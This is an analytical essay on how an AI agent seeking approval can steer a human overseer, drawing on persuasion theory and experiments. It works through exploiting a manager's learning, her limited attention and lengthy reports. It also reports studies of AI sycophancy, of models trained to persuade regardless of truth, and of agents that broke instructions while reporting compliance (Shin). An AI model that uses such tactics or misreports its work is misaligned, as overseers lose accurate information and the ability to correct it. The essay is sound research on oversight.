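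Small errors can make the agent's persuasion fail completely. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a seller of apples, a third of which are good. He calls every good apple and 49.9% of the bad ones "probably good", and sells almost two thirds of his stock. He sells nothing if the buyer thinks 32% of apples are good instead of 33.3%, if the buyer values a good one at 0.98 instead of 1, or if the seller accidentally mislabels 50.1% of the bad ones.

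An agent can leave a margin for such details, but the best margin can be hard to find. Yang and Zhang prove that no efficient method computes the exact optimum in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also give a slower method that can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, so the difficulty is unlikely to protect anyone for long. Plain recommendations can again be inferior, and with two actions and three states they may give the sender only half the payoff of richer messages.

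The gradual result needs one condition, which the approval example meets: each action must be the principal's only best choice in some state. Chen and Lin show what can happen when this condition fails. Suppose half of all projects are good. The manager gets 1 for rejecting a bad project and nothing otherwise, so she is indifferent between approving and rejecting a good one. The agent gets 1 when she approves a good project. If she approves when indifferent, the agent averages 0.5 by revealing everything. If she is even slightly inclined to reject, the agent gets nothing whatever it reports, though her own payoff is the same in both cases.

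### Errors that depend on what is at stake

People make fewer mistakes when one option is clearly better. The quantal response model captures this by making the probability of choosing an action rise with how much more it is worth than the alternative. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, apply the model to a receiver with two actions. They find that when the sender cares only about which action the receiver takes, the sender's best rule sends one favourable message for all the best states, reveals each of the other states truthfully, and gives less information to a more rational receiver.

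Applied to the approval example, their model gives the following results. The first column measures how careful she is.

| Chance that she approves a project she thinks is 60% likely to be good | Posterior the agent aims for | Approved | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.68 | 38% | 83 in 100 |
| 88% | 0.62 | 44% | 81 in 100 |
| 98% | 0.58 | 50% | 78 in 100 |
| 100% (never slips) | 0.50 | 60% | 70 in 100 |

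A manager who sometimes makes mistakes in choosing gets more decisions right than one who never does. At a posterior of 0.5 she would approve only half of the time, so the agent has to make its recommendations accurate enough to raise her posterior above 0.5. The more accurate recommendations more than make up for her mistakes. This holds only up to a point, because a manager who chose almost at random would make little use of good information.

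The agent can do fairly well without knowing how careful the principal is. Feng and colleagues prove that, when the agent's payoff depends only on the principal's action, the best rule for a perfectly rational principal earns at least half of what the agent could get by tailoring its rule to the actual one. In the second row, that rule would win about 30% approval, against 44% for the tailored rule. They also show that there is no such guarantee when the agent's payoff depends on the state as well, even with only two states.

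### Learning from experience

A principal may skip the calculation and go by what has worked before. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024), which extends the earlier paper, studies a long series of decisions in which the sender is not bound to a rule and the receiver does not know the rule it uses. The receiver learns from past reports, actions and results, and the sender may know her learning method and change its behaviour to exploit it.

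How much the agent can gain depends on which of two standards the principal's learning meets. Both are based on regret, which is how much better she could have done in hindsight.

- Under the weaker one, called no-regret, no fixed response to each report would have done noticeably better over the whole period.
- Under the stronger one, called no-swap-regret, she also could not have gained by replacing one of her actions with another wherever she took it.

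Against a receiver who meets the weaker standard, the sender can do nearly as well as a committed sender facing a Bayesian. If she meets the stronger one, the sender can't do noticeably better than that, even by varying its strategy over time. Lin and Chen show that the sender can sometimes do much better against a receiver who meets only the weaker standard, such as one who, roughly, takes the action with the best average record so far.

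This problem doesn't arise in a yes-or-no decision. With two actions, the manager can only swap rejections for approvals or approvals for rejections, and comparing her choices with always approving or always rejecting already covers both swaps. If she learns with little regret, the agent can therefore get approval only about 60% of the time.

The gap appears when she has a third option. Suppose she can reject a project, run a pilot or launch it in full. A pilot earns her 1 if the project is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while a full launch earns 2 or loses 5. She does best to launch if the project is at least 80% likely to be good, and to run a pilot if the chance is between 50% and 80%. The agent gets 1 for each launch and 0.6 for each pilot. If she is Bayesian, the agent does best to recommend launches so that 80% of the recommended projects are good. Out of 1,000 projects, she then launches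 375, which earns the agent 375 and her 225.

Now let her follow the average record of past recommendations:

1. Over the first 640 projects, the agent recommends all 192 good ones and 48 bad ones. The record is 80% good, so she launches all 240 and earns 144.
2. Over the last 360 projects, it recommends everything. The record slides from 80% towards 50%, so she runs pilots on all 360, of which 108 are good. She loses 144.

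The agent gets 240 for the launches and 216 for the pilots, a total of 456, which is about a fifth more than it could get from a Bayesian principal. The principal earns zero, but she has no regret by the weaker standard, because she would also have earned zero by piloting every recommended project or by rejecting them all. She does have regret by the stronger standard, because she would have earned 144 by rejecting every project she piloted. A good early record lets the agent persuade her to take on bad projects later, and her average falls only slowly as she does.

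She still ends up no worse off than if she had rejected everything. The same is true of any principal who learns with little regret, because her learning has to match every fixed response, including always taking her default action. She needs neither a correct prior nor knowledge of the agent's rule, so experience can restore the guarantee that the mistakes above destroy.

If the principal's average regret per decision is *r*, the agent's possible gain over the classic optimum shrinks in proportion to *r*, but its possible shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of *r*. With *r* at 0.01, for example, she might take an action that is 0.1 worse for her than the best one on one decision in ten, and the agent could lose an approval each time.

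All of this requires a long series of similar decisions and some feedback on how each one turned out. When the series is short, or results arrive years after the approvals, her average regret can be large, so the limits on the agent are looser.

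## Limited attention

Every protection so far, including learning from experience, requires the manager to read what the agent sends her. But an agent can write much faster than she can read. If she reads only part of it, the damage depends on whether she allows for the part she skipped.

Suppose the first page of each report calls the project promising. For 40 of the 70 bad projects, page nine adds a test result that rules the project out. A manager who reads to the end approves 60 projects, as she would under the agent's best rule. Now take two managers who stop after page one:

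- A wary manager knows that the bad news comes on page nine. Page one is the same for every project, so her probability stays at 0.3. She rejects everything and is right 70 times in 100.
- A trusting manager assumes that page one would have mentioned anything serious. She takes every project for one of the 60 with a clean report, half of which are good. She approves all 100 and is right 30 times.

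The wary manager is rationally inattentive, and she keeps a version of the guarantee. She can leave a report unread and get the uninformed payoff, so she reads only when she expects the benefit to cover the effort. Her average payoff, minus the effort of reading, therefore never falls below 0.7, while the trusting manager has no such guarantee. The wary manager does need some idea of how informative a report will be before she opens it.

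### When reading costs something

Suppose it costs the manager 0.05 to read a report, so that reading twenty of them is as bad for her as one wrong decision. The agent's best rule leaves her right 70 times in 100 whether she reads or not. She saves herself the trouble and rejects everything, and the agent gets no approvals. To get her to read, it has to be more selective:

1. If the agent recommends all 30 good projects and *x* of the bad ones, a manager who reads is right about 100 − *x* projects in 100.
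2. Reading 100 reports costs her the equivalent of 5 correct decisions, which leaves her with 95 − *x*.
3. Without reading she gets 70, so she reads only if *x* is at most 25.

The agent's best rule now recommends 30 good projects and 25 bad ones, and the approval rate falls from 60% to 55%.

| Cost of reading one report | Projects approved | Decisions she gets right | The same, minus her reading costs |
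|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70 in 100 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 75 in 100 | 70 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 85 in 100 | 70 |
| 0.30 | 30% | 100 in 100 | 70 |
| More than 0.30 | 0% | 70 in 100 | 70 |

The principal's extra correct decisions are worth only as much as the effort she spends reading. *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) explains why this happens when the agent knows her threshold and how much effort reading takes her. If she strictly gained by reading, the agent could include more bad projects, and it would. A tool that cut the effort of reading from 0.15 to 0.05 would therefore leave her no better off. Over 100 decisions, it would save her effort worth ten correct ones, and the agent would respond by getting ten more bad projects past her.

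Suppose instead that the principal reads recommendations for free but can pay 0.1 to find out for certain whether a project is good. A check is worth its price whenever her posterior is between 0.1 and 0.9, because without one she would decide wrongly more than 10% of the time. If she checks, the agent gets approval only for good projects. The agent does better by raising her posterior to 0.9, where she is willing to skip the check. It then gets approval for 33% of projects, and she decides correctly about 97% of the time without ever checking.

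This protection shrinks as the cost of checking rises. At a cost of 0.3, she skips the check once her posterior reaches 0.7, and the agent gets 43% of projects approved. At a cost of 0.5 or more, the limit is back at 60%. With more than two states or actions, being able to check can even hurt her, because the agent may withhold information to keep her away from a choice it dislikes.

### When she approves what she does not read

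In the examples above, the principal rejected proposals when she didn't read the report, so the agent had to make the report worth reading. If she instead approves whatever she doesn't read, the agent prefers that she read nothing.

A rational manager approves a project without reading the agent's report when her prior that the project is good is above her approval threshold. Suppose this holds and 60 projects in 100 are good. Full information would keep her from approving the 40 bad ones, which is worth 0.4 per project if each bad approval loses her 1. Even if the firm forces the agent to disclose everything, the agent can win approval for all 100 projects by making each report so long that the effort of reading it outweighs the 0.4 gain. Short, equally complete reports would have won approval for only the 60 good projects.

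With the usual prior of 0.3, it is a mistake for the manager to approve projects whose reports she hasn't read, but a workplace may require this through a rule that work goes ahead unless someone objects. The next table assumes that every report is candid and that she has time to read only some of them. The agent either has no influence over which reports she reads or chooses the order in which she reads them.

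| Reports she reads | Unread rejected, random order | Unread rejected, agent's order | Unread approved, random order | Unread approved, agent's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 88 right | 100 right | 72 right | 60 right |
| 40 in 100 | 82 right | 100 right | 58 right | 40 right |
| 20 in 100 | 76 right | 90 right | 44 right | 30 right |

The agent puts the good projects on top whether the manager rejects or approves the ones she doesn't read. This ordering helps her if she rejects them, but if she approves them, the agent is using it to keep the bad projects where she won't get to them. A manager who understood this would stop approving projects she hadn't read.

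Software organisations have already taken opposite positions on this default. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a human to review every change.

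### What the reader pays for and what the agent withholds

Economists disagree about what exactly costs the reader effort, and the agent's best report depends on the answer.

In Dall'Ara's model, effort raises the chance that the principal sees the report, and an empty report takes as much effort as a useful one. In *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) and *Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021), her effort depends on what she learns about the state. She can read as roughly as she likes, and an empty report takes no effort. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) applies the same kind of assumption to two senders. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), she must spend effort working out what the message is, including details irrelevant to her decision.

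| Model | What the sender wants | What the sender withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Lipnowski and colleagues | A good decision, whatever effort it costs her | Nothing if there is one issue; some information if there are several |
| Bloedel and Segal, shared aims | A good decision, whatever effort it costs her | How good or bad the clear-cut cases are |
| Bloedel and Segal, opposed aims | Approval | Differences among the best cases |
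| Wei | Approval | Enough that she learns less than she would choose to |
| Dall'Ara | Approval | Differences among the best cases |
| Jain and Whitmeyer | That she picks him over a rival | Nothing she would want to read, if attention is costly enough |

A sender who shares the reader's aims may still withhold information, because he cares about her decision but not her effort, and so wants her to give more attention than she would choose to. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes the solution from the full paper, *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*. The sender gives just a recommendation where the right choice is obvious and full details in the intermediate cases. The reader then focuses on the cases where her attention makes a difference, and decides better overall than if she had received everything.

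This does not apply to the approval example, which has only two states. Bloedel and Segal show that with two states, a sender who shares the reader's aims should reveal everything. The same is true with any number of states if the reader has a fixed amount of attention to use, rather than a penalty for each bit she uses, because having more to choose from then does her no harm.

Even an agent that shares the manager's aims has reason to exaggerate, so she can't take its recommendations at face value. Suppose projects vary in quality by degrees, and the manager is less likely to misread a strong recommendation than a mild one. An aligned agent wants her to approve every project worth approving, however marginal, so it would call them all excellent. Bloedel and Segal find that, without commitment, such an agent can convey at most a yes or no.

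When the agent simply wants approval, the principal's limited attention makes her chance of approving rise gradually with the strength of the message, along an S-shaped curve that is steepest where she is undecided. The lower part of the curve bends upwards, so the agent gains by grading poor projects finely. She doesn't look closely enough to tell a slightly poor project from a decent one, and sometimes approves it. The upper part bends downwards, so the agent gives all the good projects the same favourable message. If attention were free, it would use one message for the rejected projects too. The principal also adjusts her attention to the way the agent reports, which shifts the curve, and the agent has to allow for that.

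A reader who can skim does better than one who must read everything or nothing. Suppose her effort equals half the average squared distance between her posterior and her prior, which is Jain and Whitmeyer's formula with its constant set at 0.5. Full disclosure would require about 0.105 of effort per project and be well worth it. When this formula is applied to Wei's problem, the agent's best rule makes recommended projects 59% likely to be good and gets 51% of projects approved. She is right about 79 times in 100, or between 74 and 75 after subtracting her effort. The agent can't reduce this net figure to 70, because she would skim any less accurate recommendations, stay a little unsure about everything and approve less often.

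In Dall'Ara's model, the sender does not know the reader's threshold or how much she minds reading. Readers with very high or very low thresholds have more or less made up their minds, so only those in the middle read. If thresholds cluster around one value, the sender's best report reveals exactly how bad things are below a cutoff and pools everything above it. When reading takes a little effort, he sets the cutoff higher than when it takes none, and so reveals more. Dall'Ara also proves that offering each reader a choice of reports, such as a technical one and a plain one, can achieve nothing that a single report could not. If the sender profits from attention itself, as a state broadcaster does from advertising, two grades of good news can serve him better than one.

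Competition can remove the problem. Jain and Whitmeyer's example is a doctor choosing between two drugs whose makers can't lie but can decide what to publish. Doctors have good reason to be selective, since by one estimate it would take 600 hours to skim a single month's research relevant to general practice. If studying a drug takes enough effort, she studies only one and infers from that whether to prescribe it or the other. If its maker holds something back, she can study the rival's drug instead and choose just as well, so the maker gains nothing by withholding. Both firms may then publish as much as she would have asked for. When studying takes little or no effort, full disclosure is not an equilibrium. The argument also assumes that the doctor has no attractive third option and can learn as much from one firm as from the other.

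### Algorithms that choose what a person sees

Some systems save a person's attention by picking out a few facts from a long file, such as a job application or a medical record. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case and selects up to a fixed number to help the reader decide well. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and fills in the rest with averages.

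A rule that works perfectly for a sophisticated reader can work very badly for a naive one. Suppose a case has two features, one worth 0 or 1 and the other worth 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely, and the algorithm may show only one. It shows the small feature if their sum is odd and the large one otherwise.

- A sophisticated reader who sees a small feature of 1 knows that the total is odd, so the large feature must be 0. She can work out both features every time.
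- A naive reader who sees the small feature guesses 4.5 for the large one. Her average squared error is 10.25. If the algorithm had always shown her the large feature, it would have been 0.25.

Guo and Spiess show that this gap can be arbitrarily large. The best rule for a sophisticated reader can also be very hard to compute, even if the algorithm may show only one yes-or-no feature. For a naive reader, computing the best rule is manageable as long as the number of features shown is small, and Guo and Spiess recommend designing for her. In one simple setting with independent yes-or-no features, the best rule for her is to show whatever is most surprising about the case.

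In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the simulated reader's error by more than half compared with a fixed list. Her error was even lower than when she saw all 43 features other than price. The algorithm can leave out facts that could mislead a naive reader, such as a small house having a garage of the kind that usually comes with a large one.

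The algorithm helps her by choosing true facts that move her estimate to the right place, but an algorithm with a different objective could choose true facts that move it elsewhere. Guo and Spiess assume shared aims and note that a misaligned designer could deceive by not highlighting what matters most. Against such a designer, a sophisticated reader would keep her usual guarantee, while a naive one would be no safer than the manager who saw three passes out of ten tests.

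### How people review large volumes of AI output

Software firms record who reviews each change to their code, so their records can show what happens when AI produces more than people have time to read. A developer submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted the tools and kept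 rising with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

Human reviewers did not keep up:

- The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.
- Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.
- The people who still reviewed changes increasingly approved them without leaving a comment.

Faults did not visibly increase. The rates at which the company reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat.

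These changes are equally consistent with a rational reader whose own checks became less valuable once AI reviewers took over the routine ones, and with overloaded reviewers approving code with little scrutiny. He et al. did not measure how carefully anyone read, and a reviewer may approve without comment because she read the code closely and found nothing wrong. A flat reversal rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company reverses only the faults it notices. The size of the effect on output is also uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the study covered a single firm that paid for unlimited AI use. Nothing in the study suggests that the AI tools slanted what reviewers saw.

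Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who answered questions about how their work had changed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Developers also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up.

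The answers are self-reported and come from only about 9% of the people invited, so they can't show how often a reviewer approves something she would have rejected after reading it properly. The shift to higher-level review could be a sensible use of scarce attention, as long as reviewers treat the details they no longer read as unchecked.

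## How far AI systems move people in experiments

Experiments can show what people would have decided without the AI, because researchers choose what the AI argues for and compare people who talk to it with people who don't. Records of code reviews lack this comparison. In experiments, current AI systems change opinions more than skilled humans do, and sometimes change what people do with their money. It is much harder to tell whether the people who were persuaded were making a mistake.

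### Why a shift in opinion proves little

Under the earlier 80/20 rule, the manager's confidence on average rises from 30% to 52% for good projects and falls to 20% for bad ones. A researcher who tested her only on good projects would miss the fall and might conclude that the agent had manipulated her.

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pick a few claims, have someone argue for one side, and measure agreement before and after. The change in agreement doesn't show whether people responded rationally. A rational person who has never heard the arguments may well move towards that side, even if she knows the arguments are one-sided, as long as they are stronger than she expected.

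To test Bayes plausibility, researchers need questions with known answers and an AI that argues for the right answer on some and the wrong answer on others. They can then check whether people who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time.

### Language models as senders

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned the persuasion game into a test with language models as both sender and receiver. They used 475 claims from online debates and earlier persuasion research. The receiver, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, gives its position on a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender argues for the claim, in one message or over three rounds, and its score is the number of points the receiver moves.

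| Sender | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You define the best possible gain using the concave closure, but they report the gains as shares of the seven-point scale (18% for DeepSeek-R1 over three rounds) and not as shares of that maximum. A rough ceiling is easy to derive if the receiver always picks the point nearest to the position it expects to be right:

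1. After any message, the receiver's answer is at most half a point above its expected position.
2. If it updates by Bayes' rule and knows how the sender argues, its expected position stays the same on average.
3. Before the message, its expected position was at most half a point above its first answer.
4. Its answers can therefore rise by at most one point on average.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both exceeded this ceiling, so the receiver was probably not a Bayesian with a correct view of its sender. Other receivers were even easier to move. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points from a single message to Mistral-7B, and an untrained sender with three billion parameters gained 1.21. The choice of receiver made more difference than the choice of sender, so a high score is weak evidence that the sender designs information well.

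Cheng and You also had 45 people review 149 transcripts and concluded that the receiver's changes in position were reasonable in direction and size. But changes that each look reasonable can still add up to more than Bayes' rule allows.

Cheng and You trained the three-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for how far it moved the receiver, whether or not the claim was true. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38, close to the 0.44 of a model with 70 billion parameters. It also improved with receivers not used in training, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the weaknesses of one model.

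Unlike in Bayesian persuasion, the sender in this game never announces a reporting rule, so the receiver has nothing to hold it to. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to fill this gap by having the persuader explain its rule during the conversation, whereas earlier work wrote the rule into the receiver's instructions. But this explanation is itself cheap talk unless something makes the persuader follow the rule.

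In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had language models play the court. A Bayesian who has seen all the evidence reaches the same belief whatever order it came in. The models convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first, even when they were instructed to update by Bayes' rule.

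Cheng and colleagues then trained small models as prosecutors. Some practised only against Bayesian courts, and others against a mixture that included courts with biases such as base-rate neglect. The second group changed the court's beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average, and did better even against GPT-5-mini, a stronger model. This supports the earlier suggestion that training can teach an agent to adapt to a principal's errors, although the errors here were simulated.

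### People talking to AI persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study with human receivers, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

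| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have said in their place. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. This measure is closest to what persuasion theory studies, because it counts people who crossed a threshold.

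The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The same group had found earlier that providing information was a highly effective strategy and that the number of checkable claims predicted how far people moved.

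Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims. Across the 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A Bayesian who couldn't tell true claims from false ones would also treat them alike, but she would give all of them less weight. The study doesn't show whether people did so.

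In the fourth experiment, people talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results don't show that people were irrational. The policy questions have no known right answer, and the persuaders always argued in favour. The debaters had also chosen the ten policies they expected to argue most persuasively, so people new to the subject may have had good reason to change their views. Learning what a donation achieves can also be a rational reason to give more.

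By the follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. At that point, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

A Bayesian with a perfect memory can't expect her belief to drift in a particular direction. If she knew she would be 11 points less convinced next year, perhaps because she would hear the other side, she should be less convinced now. People must therefore have forgotten what they heard, moved too far at first or misjudged what they would hear later. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does suggest that an agent gains more when the principal decides at the end of the conversation than when she decides months later.

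### Experiments with known answers

Two studies compare people's beliefs with the truth. In the first, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans each looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then classified the person as "more likely" over or under 21, and the participants could revise their answers. The AI was right 76% of the time and had no stake in what they concluded, so the study measures updating without steering.

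Half of the participants learned that the AI correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. The next table compares the average response of all participants with the prediction that Bayes' rule gives from those rates.

| Belief that the person is over 21, before | The AI's verdict | Average belief after | Belief after by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
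| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

When the AI contradicted people who were nearly certain, they changed their views much more than the rule predicts, while undecided people changed theirs much less. If managers responded the same way, an agent would find it easier than the theory implies to change a firm opinion and harder to influence a close decision.

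Neither gap is clear proof of bad reasoning. The prediction assumes that the AI's verdict was independent of what the participant saw, but both came from the same photograph, so undecided people may have been right to give the verdict less weight. Before getting the AI's verdict, participants were right only 62% of the time, so many of their near-certain answers were too confident and a large correction may have been sensible.

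The comparison between the two halves of the sample matters more for the theory, which assumes that knowing the reporting rule changes how a principal responds. People who knew the AI's error rates updated their beliefs almost the same way as people who knew nothing about the AI. The AI still raised their accuracy from 62% to 66%, but most would have done better by simply following it.

The second study is closer to the approval example because the AI had a goal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of these with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to invent facts. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the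 student's group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student, and was right about half the time.

In the first experiment, the researchers told the 123 students the correct answer after each conversation, so by the fifth a student could estimate the adviser's accuracy from its record. She should switch to its answer if that estimate is higher than her own chance of being right, which averaged about 60% on the final question. Her estimate depends on what she assumed at the start, so the table gives it for a student who thought every accuracy rate equally likely and for one who ruled out an adviser worse than a coin toss.

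| Adviser's record | Estimated accuracy, any rate possible | Estimated accuracy, never worse than a coin toss | Students who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right out of 4 | 83% | 85% | 95% |
| 2 right out of 4 | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| 0 right out of 4 | 17% | 58% | 61% |

Jones and colleagues stress that 61% of students still followed an adviser that had been wrong every time. The behavior in the last row looks irrational under the first assumption, but much less so under the second, because an adviser that is right 58% of the time is worth following for any student who is less than 58% sure of her own answer. The switching rates alone can't show whether the students acted rationally.

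The students' confidence is stronger evidence against Bayesian updating. On the researchers' scale, their average confidence in their answer to the last question rose from the equivalent of a 60% chance of being right before the conversation to 88% afterwards. Their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Even a student whose adviser had a perfect record should have ended up only about 77% sure, judging by the record alone. The arguments didn't help students tell true answers from false ones, since the adviser won 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one.

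Two features of the design made the students look worse than they might elsewhere. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong. They also gave some students an adviser that was always right at first and then had an even chance of being wrong. These students had good reason to trust it, so their mistakes are like those of a principal who misjudges the agent through no fault of her own.

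Across the four experiments, people who got feedback on the right answers relied on consistently helpful AI advisers 67% of the time and on consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful advisers persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. People started out trusting the AI and lowered their trust only when they saw it make mistakes. With feedback, they followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%).

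Students in the first experiment could tell that the unhelpful adviser was often wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. The difference matters to a principal because random errors mislead her equally in both directions, while an agent with a goal misleads her in the direction it prefers.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Some people talk to a chatbot for months, far longer than the minutes a laboratory conversation lasts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users whose long exchanges with chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contain markers of sycophancy, and 21% present the chatbot as sentient. Of the users' own messages, 15.5% show delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample checked by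 hand it agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

The researchers advertised for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and received other logs from the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists referred some participants. The researchers then left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, logs in other languages, and files they couldn't read. The sample therefore contains only bad outcomes, so it can't be used to estimate how common such outcomes are among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

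The study also has no comparison group, so if chatbots flatter ordinary users just as often, the 80% figure does little to explain what went wrong for these 19. Conversations ran much longer after messages expressing romantic interest, but the researchers point out that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. The logs are consistent with the simulations in which a sycophantic chatbot pulls a Bayesian user towards false certainty, but they are equally consistent with users updating badly or the chatbot mostly echoing beliefs they already held.

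### Overseers who act on an agent's reports

The manager in the approval example repeatedly judges the agent's own work, with money at stake each time. Some studies come close to her situation. Jones and colleagues cite Benton and co-authors (2024) on language models that sabotage people's business decisions. Kovach and colleagues describe a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists gave an AI's advice too little weight compared with their own first judgement. The radiologists also seemed to treat the advice as independent of what they had seen in the same X-ray, a form of correlation neglect. They were professionals doing their own job, but the AI had nothing to gain from misleading them.

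*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) examines agents' reports about their own work. Agents asked to open each file in a set individually typically agreed, then processed the files in one batch. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the instruction in all ten sessions and broke the promise every time. Nine people tried to judge from the agents' text alone which agents had complied, and they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had.

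If an agent makes the same promise whether or not it keeps it, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a manager's belief. Shin argues that no reader could ever tell kept promises from broken ones using the text alone, but nine raters and 15 sessions are too few to establish that. The raters also had no decision to make, so the result shows that the reports were uninformative but not what an overseer would have done with them.

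None of these experiments had overseers approve or reject an agent's work while researchers recorded which projects were good and varied how the agent reported. The laboratory test of commitment did vary the reporting rule, but its senders were students. In a version with an AI agent and a prior of 0.3, overseers would be doing worse than a rational principal can in theory if the agent won approval for well over 60% of projects, or if the overseers made clearly fewer than 70 correct decisions in 100.

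## Rules a principal can use to limit steering

In the approval example, the manager waits for a report and then does what looks best. The agent exploits this by supplying the weakest evidence that will still win her approval. If she commits in advance to a rule for how she will respond, the agent has to plan around it.

### A stricter standard

Suppose the principal commits to approving a project only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The share of projects the agent can get approved then falls to at most 0.3/0.75, or 40%. Out of 100 projects, the agent recommends all 30 good ones and 10 bad ones, so she decides correctly on 90 instead of 70. She does better without gathering any evidence herself, because the agent now has to separate good projects from bad ones more carefully to get any approved.

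The stricter standard also helps a manager who gives the prior half weight. With a standard of 0.5, the agent could steer her into being right only 54 times in 100. With a standard of 0.75, she accepts a recommendation only if it is at least 4.6 times as probable for a good project as for a bad one, so the agent can recommend only 22% of the bad projects. She is then right 85 times in 100, although the projects she approves have a 66% chance of being good, not the 75% she believes.

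The promise is hard to keep. Suppose the agent recommends 43 projects, 30 of them good, so that each is 70% likely to be good. If the principal sticks to her standard and rejects them all, she decides 70 of the 100 projects correctly. If she approves them, she decides 87 correctly. An agent that expects her to approve them will recommend projects that are only 70% likely to be good, and by the same reasoning will then go lower. Rejecting every recommended project doesn't reduce the number she decides correctly when only half of them are good. It reduces that number most when the agent falls just short of her standard.

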